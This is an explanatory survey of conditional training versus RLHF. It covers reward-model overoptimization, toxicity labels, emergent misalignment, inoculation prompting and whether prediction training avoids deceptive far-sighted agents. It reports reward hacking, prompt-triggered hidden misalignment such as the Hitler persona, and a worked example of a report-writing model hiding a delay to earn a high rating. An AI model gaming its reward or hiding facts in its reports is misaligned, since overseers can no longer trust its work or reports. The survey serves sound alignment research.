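Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA got a different result in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. The single-pass method they tested was their own, so this is another comparison run by a method's inventors. They used a reward model to score about 100,000 existing answers, rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote each score into the prompt as a number. When using the 8-billion-parameter model, they put a score of 5.0 in the prompt, although most of the training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

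GPT-4 scored responses to 160 prompts, giving the conditioned model an average of 7.06 out of 10 and the PPO model 7.02. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 6.45, filtering 6.05 and reward-weighted regression 5.62. The PPO model scored higher on one half of the prompts and the conditioned model on the other. Human raters also ranked the two about equally, but they judged richness, clarity and friendliness and ignored whether the answers were true. Conditional training and the other offline methods needed about 9% of PPO's computing resources.

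For tasks with checkable answers, comparisons between RL and filtered fine-tuning provide indirect evidence. If answers are either right or wrong, filtering has the same target distribution as a perfectly learned "correct" label, provided that both use the same samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on math problems and finds that they perform similarly on easy problems, but GRPO does better on hard ones. Some of GRPO's long answers hit the length limit and were counted as wrong, but even with cut-off answers treated in the way least favorable to GRPO, it led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

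That comparison also tested other rewards as controls. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from the base model's 67.3% to 78.7%, while rewarding only the right format gave 63.7% and random rewards gave 47.7%. Each control was run only once, but the results suggest that the gain depended on rewarding correctness and didn't come from extra training alone.

Luo and colleagues' math results fit the same pattern, since their method matched GRPO only with the loop. On an instruction-following test, which was outside the training subject, the looped model scored 39.0 and GRPO 38.5, so the tie doesn't seem to be limited to math.

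### Likely causes of the gap

A label may carry too little information, which was a serious problem for binary reward conditioning in AlpacaFarm. If all annotators ranked answers the same way, the preferred answer of each pair would be a best-of-2 sample. A model that learned the positive token perfectly would then beat the starting model two-thirds of the time, at a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats. Flipping a quarter of the choices reduces these figures to 58% and 0.04 nats. Best-of-1024, by contrast, picks the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 1,024.

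The small divergence also makes the token hard to learn. On average, knowing the token can lower the training loss by at most those 0.04 nats per answer, or less than 0.001 nats per token for a 60-token answer. A label for ten equal bands carries 2.3 nats, about fifty times as much. PPO and DPO had the same noisy comparisons, but each fits a reward function to all of them, which averages out some of the noise. Each can then move the model much further. Conditional training can get part of that benefit by labeling answers with a reward model's scores, as Hu and colleagues did.

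**The model may not follow the label.** The simplest check is to ask for bad answers. When Hu and colleagues asked for a score of −5.00, their model answered a question about time management with a garbled request for Python code. Luo and colleagues' model got far more problems wrong after a negative critique. Both models had clearly learned their labels. In tool-use experiments, Zhong and colleagues added reward tokens to GRPO for models that had not learned them, since the tokens were absent from their ordinary fine-tuning. This left LLaMA's success rate at 35% and lowered Qwen's from 48.75% to 46.25%.

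**Learning bad answers may use up capacity.** This fits the AlpacaFarm result, where fine-tuning on only the preferred answers scored 4.2 points higher than binary conditioning, which had the same target. Larger models have more capacity to spare, so conditioning's disadvantage should shrink as models grow, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found a significant disadvantage only in the larger models. However, no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning up to 7 billion parameters, so there was little room for a gap to appear. Hu and colleagues' label also beat filtering, though the filter kept every answer above the average while the label specified one far above it.

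**Label-conditioned models may train on too little fresh data.** Repeatedly sampling new data from the model and retraining on it helped a great deal in Luo and colleagues' experiments. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, it removed most of the toxicity that remained when the data came from a fixed source. GRPO's advantage on hard math problems also suggests that fresh data helps, although GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which filtering doesn't. A lack of fresh data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO and offline PPO beat conditional training without any, and AlpacaFarm's Quark didn't improve on the starting model even after 390 rounds of fresh data.

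In these comparisons, one method may have been tuned better than the other. Dubois and colleagues improved PPO by changing how it normalizes advantages and by starting its value network from the reward model, which worked much better than starting from the fine-tuned model. Ethayarajh and colleagues report using DPO's default learning rate for all methods unless they state otherwise. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they give that rate as 0.0000005, a tenth of what Hu and colleagues used for conditional training at the same size. They also found that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. Their conditioned models may have learned too slowly at the default rate.

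The weak label and the learning rate are both fixable, so these tests are better evidence against binary tokens with default settings than against conditional training in general. Still, DPO did well in both outside tests with a standard recipe and without such fixes, which matters to a developer choosing a method.

### Exploiting errors in the reward model

Even if PPO reaches higher scores, a developer might prefer label-conditioned models if they were less likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of this problem. Getting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices, then optimized language models against the proxies with reinforcement learning or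 best-of-n. The gold score rose at first but later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This decline is called *over-optimization*.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

```
gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),   where d = √KL
```

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 7.4 nats from the base policy and returns to its starting value at about 55 nats.

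Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Reward labels come from an imperfect scorer too, so conditional training could in principle have the same problem.

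With human annotators, Dubois and colleagues also found that win rates for PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration rose with the reward model's score and then fell. PPO usually peaked very early, and the team's best model trained on simulated feedback came from step 40 of 390. The decline disappeared when one consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied all the feedback. The team suspects that disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in each annotator's own choices make the reward model worse.

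How far a model can safely move depends on how much feedback there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

```
gain in true reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains.

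The limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including a label-conditioned one. With AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 1%, the second term is 5.3 nats, and moving further from the base policy can't raise the limit. A perfectly learned top-10% label moves the model 2.3 nats, so a single pass stays well below 5.3. With normally distributed rewards and a perfect scorer, that label gains about 1.75σ, compared with 2.15σ for exponential weighting at the same divergence. A loop can easily go further than a single pass, since four rounds of selecting the top fifth, emptying the pool before each round, would move the model 6.4 nats from its starting point.

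Theory suggests that a single pass with a modest number of bands is fairly safe, mainly because it doesn't optimize very hard. Experiments with loops have given mixed results. Luo and colleagues take their model's lower scores from GPT-5-nano as a sign that it wasn't exploiting the scorer. But their curves compare it with GRPO at the same training step, not at the same KL divergence, so the scores might be lower only because the model had changed less. In AlpacaFarm, the reward of Quark's samples rose during training, but the finished model was no better than the starting one. That looks very much like exploitation, though AlpacaFarm used the version of Quark that is close to repeated filtering.

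Neither experiment compares label-conditioned and reward-optimized models at equal KL divergence, so neither can show that conditioning is safer for the same amount of optimization. Aouad and colleagues' set-up would suit such a test, since it has 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and a gold score for every answer. A researcher could label the answers with a proxy's scores, train models with different numbers of label bands, and compare their gold scores with those of PPO models at the same KL divergence.

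### What developers use

Developers have mostly chosen reward optimization over label conditioning. NVIDIA's SteerLM team used REINFORCE for its October 2024 model, despite its experience with conditional training. OpenAI had earlier moved from filtering to reward optimization. According to Dubois and colleagues, OpenAI's FeedME method fine-tuned models on answers that raters had given 7 out of 7, and Davinci003 was the only model in its instruction-following series to use PPO.

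*GRAIL* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a primary paradigm for tasks where a program can check the answer, and cites DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Math as strong reasoning models produced by GRPO-style training. Lower memory use was once an advantage of training on labels, but GRPO also reduces memory use by dropping PPO's critic. Zhong and colleagues estimate that this cuts it by about half.

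Companies don't publish everything about their training, so some may use reward labels without outsiders knowing. Researchers who have adopted labels recently have often combined them with other methods. Zhong and colleagues, for example, combined reward tokens with other methods and reported no results for a model trained with labeled fine-tuning alone.

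## What the low-rated examples leave in the model

Low-rated examples teach a label-conditioned model to write similar text when given the low label. Dong and colleagues measured this with SteerLM's toxicity rating. They took the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, drawn from the group with the most inappropriate replies. SteerLM 43B then answered at four toxicity settings, and Perspective scored the answers from 0 to 1.

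| Model and setting | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| SteerLM, toxicity 0 | 0.063 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 3 | 0.086 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 6 | 0.096 |
| SteerLM, toxicity 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.066 |

The highest setting raised the average by about 64%, to 0.104, which is still near the bottom of the scale. The paper doesn't report how the scores were spread, so the increase could come from slightly ruder answers throughout or from a few very toxic ones.

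### Who can ask for bad text

Dong and colleagues present the toxicity setting as a feature, useful for video game villains and for testing other systems. They acknowledge that malicious users could exploit it, and suggest letting users set only some of the ratings unless they can show an acceptable use for the rest.

That works when the developer runs the model, because the developer's program writes the label. It can't work once people run the model on their own computers, as they can with the 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model that NVIDIA released for download. If the label is ordinary text, a user can also type "toxicity:9" into the prompt even if the program has already written "toxicity:0". The program can more easily block a special reward token, because users have no ordinary way to type one.

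In Quark, each reward token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. As a safeguard, Lu and colleagues proposed erasing the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing a model, so that nobody could request those bands. They expect this to make bad output less frequent, but they say it doesn't fully solve the problem, and they report no test of it.

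Erasing a token removes one way of requesting bad text and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. GPT-2 could write toxic text before Quark gave it any reward tokens, and training on the low quantiles gave it more examples to learn from. Other inputs might therefore still produce toxic text. The safeguard also doesn't carry over to SteerLM, because its labels are ordinary words and digits that the model needs for other purposes.

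A developer could instead leave out the low-rated examples, but in Quark's experiments, training on only the best quantile nearly halved the diversity of the generated text.

### What happens without a label

A model trained on both labeled and unlabeled text can also write without a label. It then in effect predicts the label from the text so far, so its default depends on how common each label was. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, nearly every sentence counted as "bad", so a model that generated its own first token would usually produce "bad" and then write mostly ordinary text.

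A hostile conversation makes the low label seem more likely. Castillo and colleagues built their separate control channel to solve this problem.

Models can also learn such cues from unlabeled data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies this in cases of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes may also give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis.

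In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest had no fish and were harmless. The model's rate of misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" was then zero, but it rose to 4.3% when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for a user bored on a road trip. The subject of fish worked like a label marking low quality, and it affected answers well beyond recipes.

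Training on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations gave a similar result. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time if the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

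Further training can remove most of this effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models that had trained only on insecure code on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the remaining misalignment.

With explicit labels, the developer at least knows which cue to test. But if the low-rated examples share a topic or format that the high-rated ones lack, the model may learn to treat that topic or format as another cue for low-quality answers. A developer who only tests ordinary questions under the top label won't notice this. The obvious precaution is to include high-rated answers on the same topics and in the same formats, so that only the label distinguishes the good examples from the bad ones.

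### The case for keeping bad examples

Training on bad text may also help a model avoid producing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. Its internal signal for toxicity then overlaps with those for other ideas, so suppressing toxicity also damages ordinary writing.

They first checked this idea in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, so the directions for different patterns had to overlap. For each pattern, they measured the largest overlap with any other. A rare pattern's largest overlap fell sharply as they added more examples of it.

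They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens. They added 4chan posts in amounts from 0 to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained each version twice with different random seeds. Because the amount of clean text was fixed, any harm from the 4chan posts couldn't come from having less clean text.

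The team tested what the models had learned by fitting a simple classifier to the activity of each attention head, one of the network's small processing units, and measuring how well it detected toxic text. Adding 25% 4chan posts raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point but produced more heads with unusually high accuracy.

Inference-time intervention, or steering, uses those heads. For each head, the method finds the direction in which activity differs between toxic and harmless text. While the model writes, the method shifts the activity of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity. The next table compares this with other methods. Perspective scored the text from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

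| Pretraining data and method | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, polite instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, polite instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
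| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. But the model trained on them responded much better to correction. An instruction to be respectful nearly halved its score on RealToxicityPrompts but made almost no difference to the clean model. DPO was also far more effective on the model trained with 10% 4chan data, at almost the same loss. The 4chan data helped supervised fine-tuning much less, with ToxiGen scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one trained on 4chan.

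The advantage for steering is less consistent. At similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model scored better than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity under steering also began to rise again when the team added more than 10% 4chan data, though that figure may not hold for larger models or other kinds of bad text.

Li and colleagues also tested two kinds of toxicity label in pretraining, a numerical score before the text and a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. When the team requested nontoxic text, the model trained with numerical labels scored 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the model trained with sentence labels scored 19.0 and 30.1. The 4chan model with weak steering did better than both on each set of prompts and had a lower loss.

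The labels were apparently applied only to the clean text, which weakens this result as evidence against conditional training. A corpus with little toxic text gives a model few examples of what "toxic" means. A fairer test would label both the clean text and the 4chan posts, since conditional training is meant for such mixed data.

The team also measured how often an automated attack could make the models produce harmful answers to 200 requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Steering clearly helped, but the gap between the two steered models is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that toxic data makes a model more robust.

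### Using the low label only in training

In 2025, two groups concurrently proposed *inoculation prompting*, a way to train on bad examples without ever requesting a top label. The training examples include an added instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, which is left out when the model is in use.

Inoculation prompting is conditional training that uses the label in the opposite way. Quark and SteerLM attach labels so that the operator can request the best one later, whereas in inoculation prompting the developer attaches something like a low label so that the operator can leave it out. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) cites CTRL and Korbak and colleagues' pretraining as related methods, but notes that they need a label on each example. Inoculation needs only a description of what might be wrong with the dataset, and the same description can go on every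 example.

If every example carries the instruction, Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the model will behave without it, because the training data contains no such case. The model has to generalize, and most of its earlier training makes normal behavior more likely.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instruction works by making the unwanted behavior less surprising. Suppose a model answers English questions in Spanish 1% of the time, but 99% of the time when told to speak Spanish. On a Spanish training example, the choice of language adds about 4.6 nats to the loss without the instruction and only 0.01 with it. The instruction therefore leaves almost no loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general preference for English.

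One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model did both when answering unrelated questions. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards, but it still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. The separation wasn't perfect, since the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often.

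They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on harmless but odd tastes in art and music, which can also cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behavior. For example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

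An instruction that described the code as having subtle errors worked, but a similar one that only said the model writes code did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, which suggests that the method relies on what the model already associates with the instruction. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

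Wichers and colleagues tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed data, in four settings:

- **Coding.** Every training solution passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation instructions, Qwen-2-7B wrote more correct programs than it had before training.
- **Restaurant reviews.** All the reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings, and the test data reversed this pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B had lost by relying on the pattern.
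- **Flattery.** Gemma 2B trained on math conversations in which the user was always right. Most instructions that told it to assume the user was right made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, usually at a small cost in math accuracy.
- **Toxic replies.** Qwen-2-7B trained on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of five instructions made its own replies less toxic than adding a safety instruction after ordinary training did, and the working instructions slightly improved persuasiveness.

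Instructions that drew out more bad behavior before training usually gave better protection afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the idea that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising. The coding experiment fits less well, because no instruction made Qwen-2-7B hard-code answers before training. That model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it must have learned at least part of the connection between instruction and behavior from the flawed data.

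Small changes in wording could also weaken the method. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* later rebuilt the flattery test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user. Inoculation discourages flattery, but the model also has to learn to correct the user, and the training data may not contain examples of this.

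### Anthropic's test on reward hacking

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning on fixed data. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up, where the model learned *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the task as intended. Learning to hack led to misaligned behavior in other situations, as training on insecure code does. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

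Another Anthropic result shows why the choice of test matters. After the models had learned to hack, ordinary RLHF safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The inoculation instruction was present both when the model generated its attempts and when it trained on them. When the researchers instead added the instruction to finished attempts and fine-tuned on them, misalignment still spread, especially on agent tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that a model's own attempts under an instruction already show the behavior that instruction produces, so the model has less to learn about how the instruction and the behavior are linked.

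That might also explain why, as Mallen points out, general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for fine-tuning. A general instruction such as "hacking is fine" may not predict the particular hack in training examples that someone else wrote.

### Whether inoculation reduces the trait or hides it

Inoculation might reduce how much of the bad behavior the model learns, or the model might learn the behavior in full and tie it to the instruction, as a label-conditioned model is meant to do. A test without the instruction would not distinguish the two. Some of the behavior may also leak into ordinary use. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still gave misaligned answers without any prompt, though very rarely. The subtitle of the later conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* is more cautious,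 using "reduce trait expression" where the original used "suppress."

Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence that the learned behavior is tied to the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When a later question used that format, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

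The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the training instruction was restored, those models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than without inoculation. The persona also returned at substantial rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the results varied greatly between models. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

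They found the same problem with insecure code. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers under the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. Tan and colleagues had already seen misalignment return after a prompt about the security of the model's code.

In one test, training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. With that instruction in place, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when trained on its own answers and 21.6% when trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, which for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3%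 with the reasoning removed.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, ask whether the content of the instruction matters, because any fixed phrase that appears throughout training and is missing from the test could suppress what the model learned. They repeated seven earlier experiments with smaller models. In some runs they added irrelevant phrases, such as a fact about Venus, and in others they used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation instruction.

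The results varied by experiment. In one that taught writing styles, irrelevant phrases partly or fully suppressed some styles. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant phrase significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation instruction removed its benefit. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant phrases made both habits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be noise.

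Other evidence suggests that the prompt's content does matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong inoculation instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the bad behavior worked better than placebo prompts. Part of the protection remained even when the test included the instruction, which a simple association between the bad behavior and the prompt can't explain.

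A project member's comment in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting* may help explain this. The commenter suggests that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to misbehave. If so, training should make the model behave somewhat better even with the instruction in place. The Hitler experiment would be the opposite case. Telling GPT-4.1 to adopt an unexpected character presumably didn't make it act like Hitler at first, so training had to teach it to connect the two.

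The two explanations predict different results in four tests:

| Test | If the model learned less of the trait | If the model tied the trait to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant fixed phrase, then remove it | The trait appears as usual | The trait disappears |
| Train with many rewordings of the instruction | The trait stays rare | The trait becomes more common |
| Restore the instruction after training | The model behaves much as it did under that instruction before training | The trait is at least as common as without inoculation |
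| Measure a wanted trait from the same data | It survives | It disappears too |

No single test is conclusive. A model could tie the trait to the instruction's meaning rather than its exact words, and rewording the instruction wouldn't reveal that. Restoring the instruction is more informative, but only if researchers also give it to the original model and to an uninoculated one. Wichers and colleagues compared inoculated models with uninoculated ones and found that inoculation made two of the six models more likely to follow a request for the bad behavior, but not the other four. The effect therefore probably depends on the model and the data.

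Relearning would be a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune an inoculated model and the original model on the same few bad examples, without any instruction, and measure how quickly the trait appears in each. If the trait appeared much faster in the inoculated model, that would show the model had kept the ability. The same test would show whether erasing Quark's low-reward tokens removes the ability to write toxic text or only one way of asking for it.

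## Whether conditioning avoids training a far-sighted agent

Besides a model that keeps a bad habit, alignment researchers worry about one that plans ahead for a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because that serves the goal. Some prefer conditioning to RLHF because conditional training only teaches the model to predict the next token. The gradient never reinforces a token for what it leads to later.

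Suppose a model writes weekly status reports, and the operator asks for one with the label "rating: high". The records in the prompt show that the launch is three weeks late. The model learned from past reports on late projects, and managers had rated those reports without seeing the records.

| Past report on a late project | Share of reports | Rated high | Rated middle | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
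| Admits the delay | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Hides the delay | 20% | 60% | 25% | 15% |

By Bayes' rule, asking for "high" raises the model's chance of hiding the delay from 20% to 60%. Conditioning therefore doesn't guarantee an honest report. The researchers hope that the model hides the delay only because it is predicting people who did, not to get a high rating.

### The argument from prediction

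In conditional training, somebody has already written the text. If an old report begins "The launch is on schedule", training makes "on" more probable after "The launch is" because that word came next. RLHF has the model write the whole report and then scores it. In simplified form, the two updates are

```
conditional training:  Σ ∇ log p(token | label, prompt, earlier tokens)
policy gradient:       Σ (score − expected score) × ∇ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)
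```

The score of the finished report multiplies every term in the second line, so the opening sentence becomes more probable if the manager liked the report as a whole. The first line has no such factor. The model also can't make later predictions easier by predicting a convenient word now, because the next word comes from the old report whatever it predicts.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls such a predictor myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. The paper gives two main reasons why training on prediction is less likely to produce a deceptive agent. The first is that such an agent has to care about the future, which the loss doesn't directly encourage. The second is that deception is most likely when the intended goal is much more complicated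 than some simple long-term goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is very complicated, but "predict the next token" is simple for a model that already knows a lot about the world. However, the model must also learn which stream of data it is predicting, and the paper acknowledges that this adds complexity, which weakens the second reason.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Korbak and colleagues made a similar case for their labeled pretraining. They added that a model trained offline can't influence its own training data. They also argued that a model conditioned on "good" is still recognizably a predictor of web text, whereas RLHF makes it "far less clear what we're conditioning on". They offered these arguments as hypotheses, and their experiments didn't test for long-term goals.

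### Text written by planners

A project leader who plans to ask for more money at the end of a status report may soften the bad news at the start, so a model has to infer the writer's plan to predict the opening well. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a good predictor of people will therefore contain mechanisms for long-term planning. Gradient descent might then repurpose those mechanisms to pursue a goal of the model's own. They consider this especially likely if the model is later trained with reinforcement learning.

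Next-token training can make a transformer's internal computation somewhat far-sighted, because later positions can use the internal activity from earlier ones. While processing the first paragraph, the model can store information that is useful only for predicting the fourth, and gradients from the fourth paragraph encourage it to do so.

The 2023 essay *using predictors in corrigible systems* gives the best reply to this. It distinguishes goal-seeking in the text from goal-seeking by the model. A novelist can write a swindler's letters without wanting anybody's money, and a model can likewise predict a scheming report without caring whether the scheme works. Storing information for later makes the predictions more accurate and need not bias them towards any outcome. A model with a goal would have to make some tokens more probable than they are in the data, and the loss penalizes that.

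This is a good reply for text like the training data but a much weaker one for unfamiliar situations, because a deceptive agent could predict accurately throughout training and act on its goal only afterwards.

The planner behind the text may also be another AI, since language models now write much of the data for fine-tuning. The essay argues that even if a deceptive model wrote all the training reports and behaved well in every one, a predictor trained on them would probably not reproduce the deception elsewhere, because nothing in the reports shows it. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, since supervised fine-tuning alone can cause it. But the experiments that found this used training examples with visible faults, so they don't show what happens when every example looks clean.

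### A label that depends on the ending

The managers rated whole reports, and the label comes before the first word. A high-rating label therefore makes a token more probable if it raises the chance that the finished report is rated highly, and less probable if it lowers that chance.

In the example, 20% of all reports on late projects earn "high". The share is 60% among reports that open by saying the launch is on schedule, so conditioning on "high" makes that opening three times as likely. Only 10% of reports that open by admitting the delay earn "high", so conditioning halves that opening's probability. The model's first sentence therefore depends on how a manager would rate the finished report, although the manager's score never appeared in the gradient.

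Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, reaches a similar result for a model that samples in proportion to exp(reward). To do this one step at a time, the model must multiply each action's ordinary probability by the average of exp(total reward) over everything that might follow, which requires looking ahead to the end of the episode. This look-ahead doesn't require training data from agents that planned, since Decision Transformer found shortest paths after training on random walks.

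In effect, conditional training shifts the influence of later consequences from the gradient to the data. For a single response, the model's planning horizon is the same as under RLHF, where the score also covers only that response.

Developers can shorten the look-ahead by labeling smaller pieces of text, as Korbak and colleagues did with sentences. The label on an opening sentence then depends only on that sentence. But a status report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is fine, and no sentence-level label would catch that.

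### Selection over many rounds

Korbak and colleagues' point about offline training no longer applies once the model's own reports go back into the training data, as in Quark's loop. If the developer trains only on the newest reports and the managers' habits stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of hiding the delay by six. The share of reports that hide it rises from 20% to 60% after one round, 90% after two and 98% after three. Hiding the delay spreads because of its effect on the rating, as it would under policy optimization.

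Hubinger and colleagues think that OpenAI's FeedME, which fine-tuned models on highly rated samples, is probably "essentially the same as just doing the RL update directly". They also point out that a model trained on its own outputs may come to recognize that it is predicting itself. Any output would then be a correct prediction, so predictive accuracy would no longer constrain what the model writes.

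Marks proposes keeping a fixed share of human examples in the data, such as half. With the numbers above, the rate of hiding the delay would then level off at about 87%, which is lower than 98% but still more than four times the rate among the human authors.

Marks also expects new tricks to spread slowly enough for people to notice them. Suppose a model always aims for the top 5% of its last 10,000 attempts, and one of those top 500 attempts exploited a scoring error. A model that switched to the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more common.

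A commenter on the post objected that a single enormous score could overturn the model's estimate of the whole range of possible rewards and change its behavior at once. Marks replied that a program calculates the cutoff from the stored attempts, so the target doesn't depend on that estimate. This answers the objection for percentile labels, but not if the developer favors attempts in proportion to exp(reward), because one enormous score could then dominate. Marks is more nervous about that version.

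A trick takes longer to spread if it starts out rare. If the label marks the top fifth of reports, a trick found in one report in 10,000 needs at least five rounds to pass 10%. Hiding a delay is already common among people, so it would take over almost immediately.

More rounds of the loop strengthen the selection for pleasing reports, but they don't make the model look beyond the current report unless its reports affect which prompts or ratings the developer collects next. For example, a report that exaggerates this week's delay to make next week's news look better would get a worse label this week, so the loop wouldn't favor it.

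### What a high rating implies about the author

A predictor treats the label as evidence about where the text came from. Suppose the prompt doesn't include the project's records, half of all projects are late, and honest reports on on-time projects earn "high" 60% of the time. Without a label, the model would say the launch is on schedule in 60% of its reports. With "high", it would say so in 90%, mostly because a high rating suggests that the news was good. A commenter on Korbak and colleagues' post raised a related worry that a model trained to produce nontoxic text would in effect describe a world unlike ours, but later said this might rest on a misreading of the paper.

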